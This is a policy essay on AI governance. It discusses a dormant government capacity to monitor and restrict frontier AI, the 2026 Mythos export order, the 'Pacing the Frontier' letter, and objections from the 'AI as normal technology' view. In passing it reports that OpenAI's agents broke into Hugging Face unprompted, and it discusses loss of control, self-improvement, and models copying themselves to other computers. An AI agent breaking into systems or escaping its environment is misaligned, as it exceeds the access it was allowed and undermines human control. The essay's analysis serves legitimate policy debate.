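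The events of June 2026 are a real example to which the argument applies. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the US government reacted to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws. Some officials wanted a licensing system, which Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared to the approval process for new drugs. In early June the White House settled for voluntary testing. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline because of a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. The government also held back OpenAI's latest model, and lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

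The Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that companies did not know what they had to do to release a model, and that the administration did not seem to know either.

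Many of the critics were sceptics of regulation, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the episode "nothing to celebrate". According to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, they expected companies to delay new models for fear of arbitrary orders. Some pessimists also thought the episode did harm. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* objects that the order slowed the developer most concerned with safety, and that it might slow American companies relative to Chinese ones for no good reason.

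Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect worse if nothing changes. They think political leaders will turn to the military and intelligence services where civilian agencies lack the expertise to deal with a dangerous model. Those services tend towards secrecy and central control, have little sympathy for open-weight models, and might persuade leaders to ban them outright. A company that found a dangerous biological capability in its own model might also hesitate to tell a government that could respond arbitrarily, which would leave officials less time to prepare.

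Leicht and Phillips-Robins address part of the argument to libertarians. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who dismisses many of these concerns, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that people who oppose regulation will not win every argument during an emergency, so they would do better to help design narrow interventions beforehand.

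Avoiding a panic adds a benefit to the left side of the inequality. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an unprepared government would impose a panicked restriction costing $1 trillion, and that preparation would halve this chance. The expected saving is $10 billion. Together with the sceptic's original $10 billion, this exceeds the $15 billion cost of a capacity with a 1% chance of wrongful use. If the chance of wrongful use were below 0.5%, preparation would be worthwhile even for someone certain that AI would never need restricting.

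All this assumes that preparation makes panic less likely, but it could make panic more likely. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators with a hammer might "hallucinate nails". Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than produce new ones. If so, having a well-designed mechanism makes a government more likely to respond well to a real crisis, which raises *s*, but also more likely to use the mechanism when the crisis is imaginary, which raises *w*.

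The June order fits this pattern, since the Commerce Department already had the power it used and lacked only a clear standard for using it. The episode is therefore a better argument for building expertise and agreeing on triggers than for creating more shutdown powers, which might have made the same mistake easier if they had no clear trigger.

Some sceptics share the fear of panic but conclude that governments should show more restraint. A May 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner warned that if the administration gave up its light-touch approach because of one capable model, it would probably regulate more harshly when stronger ones arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a government that fails to prepare may have to take extraordinary action later, but they would prepare by investing in resilience. They worry that once governments start restricting models, they will keep demanding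 more power as capabilities advance. These sceptics can accept the whole overreaction argument without wanting a layer that can restrict models.

### Using the same idea to argue for waiting

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality" because it keeps the government's options open. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, had already cited the value of keeping options open to argue against passing AI laws.

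Both arguments draw on the idea of a real option, which is the right to make a business decision later without having to make it. A company might buy the field next to its factory so that it can expand if demand grows. The field has value even if the company never builds on it, and it is worth more when future demand is harder to predict.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) argues that regulators already hold an option of this kind, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A premature law gives up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to cover the lost value of waiting as well as its direct costs. Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves the public unprotected, because federal bodies had already issued more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI and could use consumer protection law and product recalls.

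The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, a longer version of Rinehart's argument, concentrates on bills in Texas and Virginia that, unlike a dormant capacity, would have imposed duties immediately. The Texas bill covered developers, distributors and users of AI systems, of any size, and required an assessment of each important use. Winter and Bullock also want to avoid early regulation of this sort. On existential risk, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention", which suggests that he might accept some monitoring.

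Rinehart still disagrees with Winter and Bullock. Rinehart objects to legislators delegating their work to a new agency, because its officials could later tighten the rules on everyone, whereas Winter and Bullock would let an agency define a frontier model. More fundamentally, Rinehart assumes that the government already has the option to act later, while Winter and Bullock think it still has to acquire that option. Legal authority gives officials little ability to respond if they cannot tell whether a model is dangerous.

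Who is right depends partly on which mistakes would be harder to undo. The economist Robert Pindyck studied the same problem for pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). Governments have a reason to wait until the damage is better understood if a policy would force companies to spend money they can never recover, and a reason to act before the evidence is complete if the pollution does permanent damage. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both reasons.

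Pindyck's basic model shows how strong the case for waiting can be. Pollution builds up over time, and the harm from each unit changes unpredictably from year to year. An ordinary analysis recommends cutting emissions as soon as the expected future harm from one more unit equals the cost of preventing it. When that cost can't be recovered and the future harm is uncertain, Pindyck finds that society should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times this break-even level. Here γ is above 1 and gets closer to 1 as uncertainty grows, which makes the factor larger. With a discount rate of 4%, no expected trend in the harm and annual volatility of 20%, γ equals 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level.

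A sceptic could fairly object to a permanent restriction on AI, which would impose large costs that nobody could recover. The objection is weaker against hiring experts or testing models, because a government can stop paying for these if the danger fades. But institutions can outlast their purpose. A Lawfare article on laws that are hard to repeal cites a Californian flammability rule for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health risks people understood only later. An expiry date for a monitoring programme would reduce this risk and make the programme easier for a sceptic to accept.

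The damage in Pindyck's model also builds up gradually, so society can watch it and react. The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar assumption in its own case for waiting. It praises a 2004 US law on commercial spaceflight as a model of restraint. That law barred safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, while the Federal Aviation Administration went on licensing launches and investigating accidents. The law is also a good example of dormant capacity, because the monitoring layer ran throughout and a serious incident was the trigger for the restricting layer.

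The law suited spaceflight because the passengers had accepted the risk in writing and one accident would harm few people, so regulators could wait for the first failure and learn from it. If the feared event is a catastrophe, powers triggered by serious harm would come too late. The trigger would have to be a warning sign, such as a test result.

Waiting also has less value when preparation is slow. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) examines how uncertainty affects investment when a project takes time to complete. Greater uncertainty reduces investment when the delay is short, as real options theory usually predicts, but it can at first increase investment when the delay is long enough. The longer the delay, the wider the range of uncertainty over which this happens, because a company that waits for good news before building may have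 nothing to sell when the news arrives. The result concerns profits, but a government that starts training inspectors only after an alarm has much the same problem.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins give examples of how much the delay can vary. After Anthropic announced Mythos, companies that maintain important software used a private version to find and fix flaws, and a few weeks' notice may have been enough for them. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take far longer. Decisions about chip exports also must come early, because chips are hard to recover once exported.

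The option argument is therefore stronger for some parts of a dormant capacity than for others. Governments can often issue an order to stop quickly, as the Commerce Department showed, so a sceptic loses little by leaving new shutdown powers until later. Expertise and tested evaluation methods take years to develop and are fairly hard to abuse, so the case for developing them early is strong even at a low *p*. Tracking chips is the difficult case because it becomes harder the longer a government waits, but it is also among the most intrusive parts of the capacity. A sceptic who expects never to need it has good reason to ask who would hold the records.

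## What people on different sides have agreed to in writing

If the insurance argument is sound, people with very different estimates of the risk should be able to sign the same document, as long as it restricts nothing until a stated condition is met. Two documents partly test this. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter about building the means to slow AI development.

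### Why a condition attracts people who disagree

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a restriction on AI research would cost $1 trillion. A sceptic who accepts it today accepts the full cost. If it takes effect only when a model crosses a danger threshold, and the sceptic sees a 1% chance of that, the expected cost is $10 billion. A pessimist who puts the chance at 60% expects the restriction to apply when it matters. Both can accept the same text because they have different forecasts of whether the restriction will take effect.

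A well-chosen trigger gives sceptics another reason to agree. They lose little, because the restriction would apply only if the future turned out differently from what they expected, and by then they might want it too. For example, a rule might require a developer to stop improving a model that could carry out 80% of the steps involved in copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there. Work could resume once the developer had shown that the danger was under control.

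Pessimists can have their own reasons to prefer a pause that begins only after a specified test result. A later pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study, and the result might persuade governments to keep the pause in place longer. A rule is also easier to pass if nobody has to give up something they already do.

However, a conditional rule is harder to explain and easier to evade than a flat ban on training models above a certain size. Evaluators have to notice a dangerous ability in time, and a developer that wants to carry on has a motive to hide it. The two camps also want different triggers. Sceptics are most comfortable with one that requires unmistakable evidence, which pessimists would expect to arrive too late.

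### Deciding whether the condition has occurred

A conditional agreement can also fail years after everyone has signed it, when someone has to judge whether the condition has been met. As the condition gets closer to being met, a sceptic who signed because it seemed remote has reason to interpret it narrowly, while a pessimist has reason to interpret it broadly.

AI companies have already made conditional promises of this kind, and people already disagree about them. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they keep their promises, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 OpenAI promised to stop development at a "critical" level of risk until it had strong safeguards, and Meta promised to stop at that level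 if it could not reduce the risk. Sanders argued that the conditions for stopping had been met, citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the recent use of AI to create new viruses.

OpenAI's promise left room for dispute at several points. Nolan reports that outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed the company's critical threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm it. In August the company invoked that threshold for another model, Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear he still wanted to release it soon. Astra was on the market by early September, according to the introduction to an Agenda Pública (2026) interview with an OpenAI executive. OpenAI may have kept its promise, which was to halt only until strong safeguards were in place, but an outsider cannot tell without knowing how good those safeguards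 were.

A party can also withdraw before the condition occurs. In June 2026 Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had weakened an earlier pledge to halt development if it became dangerous. The company attributed the change to a political climate that now valued national competitiveness over precaution. The pledge was voluntary, and a law or treaty would be harder to abandon. But even a binding rule would need someone other than the developer to decide whether a model had met the condition.

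### What the joint essay covers

The joint essay grew out of a workshop that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, hosted in July 2025. For two days, participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future of AI and were surprised to find none. One participant, Nicholas Carlini, then drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on. One camp was Narayanan and Kapoor, and the other was Lifland and two fellow forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

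The three forecasters' median estimates for when "strong AGI" would arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Even so, the essay in Asterisk lists eleven points of agreement.

| Shared position | Relevance to a dormant capacity |
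|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will spread gradually and serve mostly as a tool | Suggests there is time to prepare |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology | Comes closest to a shared warning sign |
| 3. AI may match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Suggests these tests would make poor triggers |
| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple chores | Suggests there is time to prepare |
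| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Gives governments a reason to understand it |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Supports safeguards that work even on a misaligned model |
| 7. Current AI should not control critical systems by itself | Limits how people use AI, starting now |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Supports the monitoring layer |
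| 9. Governments need the expertise to track AI | Supports the monitoring layer |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Counts against broad limits on use |
| 11. A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Supports the monitoring layer |

The eighth point goes further than many existing laws. Both camps want independent auditors to evaluate models during training as well as at the end of it. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models. Under the ninth point, governments would evaluate models themselves, particularly where national security is at stake, and help solve coordination problems, such as when someone other than an AI company has to put a defence in place.

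The eleventh point is the most surprising, because the camps disagree about the danger behind it. The forecasters think AI systems improving their successors could cause an explosion of new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent this. Yet all five agree that if capabilities did advance rapidly in secret, the result might be catastrophic. They want governments to watch for this and companies to quickly publish information about their latest capabilities and safety incidents.

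These points cover much of a monitoring layer, but not the more intrusive parts, such as chip tracking and data centre inspections. None of the eleven would give a government the power to slow or stop AI development. The closest is the advice under the sixth point to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. That limits what people entrust to AI, but developers could still build more capable models.

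The essay covers only what everyone could accept about the next few years, so the absence of such a power does not prove that Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it. But Lifland has since called for a pause, so the omission probably reflects what the other side was willing to sign. The third point also shows why a shared trigger would be hard to find, since both camps expected AI to do extremely well on existing tests but disagree about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could get superhuman scores on a programming test and still be unable to replace a programmer, so a high score would not persuade them that the danger had arrived.

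### Why a middle position is hard to hold

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they doubt that anyone can take a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They regard the two views as coherent accounts of how technology affects society, so someone who takes parts from each may end up with contradictory beliefs. For the same reason, they say, if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong as a whole than slightly wrong.

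They hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long series of decisions separates a new capability from its effects on society. Governments and organisations can intervene at many points in that series, so how fast laboratories develop capabilities matters less. They apply this reasoning even to AI that improves itself.

The conditional argument works best on a sceptic who thinks that slowing development would be the right response to a danger that will probably never appear. It is less persuasive to Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that slowing development would be the right response in most of the futures they can foresee. They would have less to object to in a restriction that applied only under certain conditions, but they would still doubt that it was useful.

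They care more about agreement on policy than on beliefs, and warn that if the camps cannot achieve even the easy measures, there is little hope for radical ones. In a passage that the joint essay repeats, they grant that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform parts of the economy. They think such capabilities are necessary but not always sufficient for a large effect on society. As part of a trigger, a warning system built by sceptics might be more credible to other sceptics than one built by people who expect a catastrophe.

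### Shared forecasts that have already failed

The camps could agree on policy partly because they expected the next few years to be fairly calm. Under the fourth point, all five thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction failed within a year. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten major open problems in mathematics, as thezvi notes.

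AI had also begun to do experimental research. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored results on a scale from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model could do with correct training answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

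The first point also included a shared expectation that AI would be unable to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI arrived. By June 2026 the testing organisation METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. The prediction about tests is holding up better, as models have already reached the top of the scale on SWE-bench, a software engineering test named in the joint essay.

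Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that none of this refutes their main thesis, which is about how fast AI changes society. They wrote in the guide that a breakthrough in capabilities should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model make anyone more confident in it. That is consistent, but it means the failed forecasts bring them no closer to accepting restrictions. The failures give everyone else reason to put less trust in the shared assumption that there is time to prepare. The policies the camps agreed on become more urgent, since governments may have less time than either camp thought to hire experts and arrange audits.

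### From Anthropic's statement to an industry letter

Well-known sceptics put their names to the joint essay, but it does not address a power to restrict AI, which is a subject of the July 2026 letter. The letter followed a 4 June statement by the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, calling for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who wrote the statement with Marina Favaro, told CNN that the company was driving a car with an accelerator and no brake pedal.

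Clark and Favaro wrote that a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They expect this to be harder than verifying earlier arms agreements. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that kept training in secret might take the lead. Earlier treaties also took decades of work on inspections and trust, and Clark and Favaro think the world has less time than that.

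On 28 July employees of Anthropic and its rivals published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support international work on tools, both technical and institutional, for deliberately controlling how fast automated AI development advances. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they leave open what the tools would be, what would trigger their use and who would decide.

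Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared. Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 two weeks later. The table combines a launch-day list from the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, with an estimate, quoted by thezvi, of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening. The estimate uses staff numbers from LinkedIn.

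| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of all signatures | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

Many senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was notably absent.

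Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic connected it to its own research on AI self-improvement. OpenAI said that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help the US government and other laboratories develop the tools to do so. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore partly a statement by the companies, even though individual employees signed it.

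### What the signatories disagree about

The comments signatories left beside their names are better evidence for the conditional argument than the number of signatures, because they give very different reasons for supporting the same request.

Some of them are pessimistic. Leo Gao of OpenAI warns that AI's ability to create better AI could reach a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimates a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse.

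Other signatories are much less worried. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, writes that "the most likely outcomes are good" but that the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to prepare for. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but thinks it could become so within a couple of years. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and adds that "we may never need it". Song signed on the grounds that nobody can safely invent a system for pacing in the middle of a crisis.

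Dean Ball is the most telling example because he is best known as a critic of AI regulation. He is now Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. Ball does not know "whether or when it may be necessary" to slow AI development, but he thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. In September, speaking as a private citizen, he repeated that governments should have the means to slow AI if circumstances require it. The slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

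A few people signed largely because they fear a bad slowdown. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, believes pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, so he prefers a careful plan to a sudden reaction. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many pause proposals would put AI in too few hands, and wants to design something better before an emergency. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI calls his endorsement "conflicted" because he distrusts what governments might do with such powerful technology. All three make a version of the argument about an unprepared government, even though they might oppose the restriction itself.

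Altman gave another reason on a podcast, where he said that developers might have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same result, which they call resilience, but would pursue it without slowing developers down.

### How far the letter reaches beyond the industry

The signatories hold a wide range of views, but they don't include the sceptics who matter most to the insurance argument. Even the calmest named signatories tend to believe something extraordinary may happen soon. Hadfield expects AI research to accelerate, and Ball expects superhuman AI within 20 years. An anonymous Google employee is closer to a sceptic and would rather spend time on understanding AI "even if the risk is very low". An anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models, but worries about attacks on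 badly protected hospitals.

People who expect slow progress or strong defences are unlikely to choose to work at these companies, and colleagues may have influenced one another. Only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed the letter by the first evening. The others may have disagreed with it, not seen it, or not wanted to take a public position. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some people thought speaking openly could harm them.

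Outside the industry, people who reject the letter's premise about self-improvement, such as those at the Internet Governance Project, have little reason to support its request. thezvi suggests that much of the quarrel over the letter comes from different ideas of what "fast" means. He argues that the letter's opponents and most of its signatories want AI to progress quickly by historical standards, and that signatories mainly want to avoid an acceleration that opponents do not expect.

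If so, the opponents should find the request easy to accept, since they expect nobody to need the tools. Many still oppose it, which suggests they think the tools could do harm even while unused. thezvi reports that some of them see any preparation for international coordination as a step towards tyranny. They are objecting to wrongful use rather than to the estimate of risk.

### How readers interpreted the wording

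The letter's wording was open enough for so many people to sign, but it also allowed very different interpretations. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause", but Deseret News summarised the request as a call to slow development until people can be sure of controlling the models. Sanders described it as a call for a pause button and then demanded that the companies pause. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter and argued for "clear, mandatory rules" on AI.

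Other politicians wanted more than preparation. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This is a warning to sceptics who signed, or thought of signing, on the understanding that nobody would use the tools for now, because within weeks politicians had begun to treat support for the tools as support for using them.

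Some pessimists think the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that proposed the Off Switch, welcomed it as progress but called it "softpedaling". He objects that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. He also sees little use in better security and oversight once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

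thezvi prefers that sentence too, but thinks the word "stop" would have cost the letter many signatures. This is probably right, given how many signatories say that they do not want AI development to stop. It also shows how limited the agreement is. A text that was explicit about a halt would have lost people like Ball, and one that ruled out a halt might have lost people like Carroll.

### Suspicion of commercial motives

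Critics had already questioned the companies' sincerity in June. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down" and thinks its leaders want to continue at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". The timing encouraged such doubts, because Anthropic had raised money in late May at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public in the same week as its statement. Such a company may benefit if investors believe its product is about to change the world, and a coordinated slowdown might also protect its lead.

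This is a good reason not to treat the letter as neutral testimony about how close the danger is. It is a weaker objection to the request, which could be sensible even if some of its supporters stand to gain. The commercial interests are also mixed. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a real slowdown could be very expensive for the companies and for employees who own shares in them.

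Signing a conditional request requires almost no sacrifice, however, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would do when the time came. Anthropic has promised to slow down only if its rivals verifiably do the same, which may never happen. Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. The training delay that Anthropic announced at the end of November, as Lotz reported, is evidence of its sincerity, although its retreat from its earlier pledge is evidence against it. OpenAI also paused training of its own models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios.

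### An attempt to make the request specific

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes faster technological progress, has tried to turn the letter into policy. It found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. It was less sure how serious the risks would be or whether pacing was a good answer, since the arguments on both points are more qualitative. It also called the term "pacing" vague and proposed an if-then rule instead.

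Under that rule, officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that research. Those resources could go towards new products and services, or towards research that makes AI safer or society more resilient. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute suggests that concrete thresholds could help the camps compromise, because part of their disagreement is about how much automation is possible.

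The institute recommends 23 near-term measures, none of which would give the government power to halt AI development at home. It chose measures that are either cheap or useful even if the risks never appear, and that a government would find hard to misuse. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, laws on transparency and whistleblowing, and a data centre for testing ways to verify what its chips are doing. They also include tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would restrict some companies immediately.

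This list overlaps heavily with what Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in the joint essay, particularly on transparency, expertise and resilience. The institute's list grew out of a letter about slowing AI down, whereas the essay's sceptics accepted much the same measures but doubted that anyone should slow AI down. The threshold and the consequences for a company that crosses it remain in dispute. The institute leaves the threshold numbers to later analysis, so neither camp has yet had to accept or reject one.

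## The objection from AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would support much of the Institute for Progress's list. They object to the other parts of a dormant capacity because they think restricting AI is a poor way to protect people from it, whatever the size of the risk. In the insurance argument, they dispute the size of *s*, the amount by which preparation raises the chance that a restriction succeeds. Preparation is a bad purchase, even at a low price, if the restriction will probably fail anyway.

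They first made this case in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and returned to it in a second essay there in May 2026 to answer the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view that AI will change jobs slowly but worries much more than they do about its dangers. He thinks extraordinary government action is justified because even developers cannot predict what new models will be able to do.

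### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it is precautionary, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

"AI as Normal Technology" addresses restrictions in force, especially limits on what companies may release. It does not discuss powers that a government holds but never uses, so applying the marks to a dormant capacity extends the paper's reasoning.

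A measure is precautionary if it restricts people to prevent harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out such measures, but they are more suspicious of them when a less restrictive measure could address the same risk. The restricting layer restricts nobody while it is idle, and if a government later uses it, the trigger will have provided some evidence that was missing when the law passed. The monitoring layer is more precautionary, because it would burden companies from the first day over a danger that might never appear.

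Kapoor and Narayanan also think limits on release burden the wrong people. When a criminal misuses a model, the government restricts the company that built it and everyone who had a good use for it. A dormant capacity would postpone most of this burden, but an intrusive version would impose some of it immediately. For example, if governments adopted the chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty as a preparatory measure, it would bind even universities that had never trained a dangerous model.

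This complaint is weaker when the developer causes the harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any outside criminal telling them to. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. A power to halt a developer after such an incident would at least be used against the party responsible.

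Governments bypass the normal process when they act through emergency declarations or executive orders. A dormant capacity could be better than having no plan, because a legislature can debate the trigger while nothing is urgent. Officials who improvise have to stretch their existing powers, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. But if the law lets one official declare that the trigger has been met, and nobody can challenge that decision, the legislature has only approved the bypass in advance.

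A reserve power with a narrow legal trigger and light reporting duties would therefore be fairly ordinary by these standards, unlike a worldwide register of chips created by executive order.

### Why they expect restrictions to wear away

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI would be harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. These efforts had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a government or rich company can easily afford a large training run.

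Training a model to a given level of capability also gets cheaper over time. If the cost halved every year, a rate invented for illustration, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $3 million in five years. A regulator that began with the few companies able to spend $100 million would then have to watch every organisation able to spend $3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their 2025 essay that effective restrictions would require "increasingly draconian measures".

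Open-weight models make restrictions lose their effect faster. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that, in cyber capabilities, the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. If a government stopped a company from releasing a model that was unusually good at hacking, anyone might be able to download a similar one about half a year later.

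Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to delay this for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to closed ones. It would need a licensing system, which might soon give officials control over what researchers can publish. They therefore ask people who propose extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, such as whether every new model would need approval and whether researchers who build frontier AI could still move to another country. If proponents cannot answer, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect their demands to grow. They also worry that each powerful digital technology after AI could bring a further expansion of government power.

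Their historical examples show that escalation is a real danger, but that courts and legislatures have sometimes reversed it. Terrorist attacks using dynamite helped bring about the growth of FBI surveillance. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also retreated from its controls on encryption software.

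Another concern is that restrictions can fail suddenly. Narayanan discusses the consequences with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, in the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* If weak models spread first, Narayanan says, defenders meet small versions of each problem and develop a kind of immune system. But if a restriction holds for years and then collapses, perhaps because someone steals a model's parameters or discovers a much cheaper way to train, the first dangerous model that defenders face would be a powerful one.

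This argument is much weaker against an unused power. While the restricting layer is idle, models spread as they otherwise would, and defenders get their practice. Falling training costs, however, would weaken an unused power as surely as an active one. A law limited to training runs above a certain size might miss most of the dangerous ones several years later, and officials might discover this only when they tried to use it. To keep the idle power usable, a government might have to monitor more and more organisations. Some of the escalation that Kapoor and Narayanan fear could therefore happen even if nobody restricted a model.

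They also think that restrictions divert attention from better defences. Politicians find restrictions appealing because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk and because the executive can act alone. Protecting hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. An unused Off Switch might add to the neglect of these defences if it let politicians feel they had already dealt with the problem.

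There is little evidence for this effect. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that people were accusing governments of underinvesting in pandemic prevention long before the debate over AI. They say the record on resilience is weak mainly because the US government has become bad at making and carrying out ordinary policy. Giving up on restrictions would not fix that problem.

### Defending computers and preventing disease

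Kapoor and Narayanan's most developed example of resilience is cybersecurity. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, including worms, which copy themselves from one computer to the next and have caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their products automatically, repairing flaws more reliably and paying outsiders to report them, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

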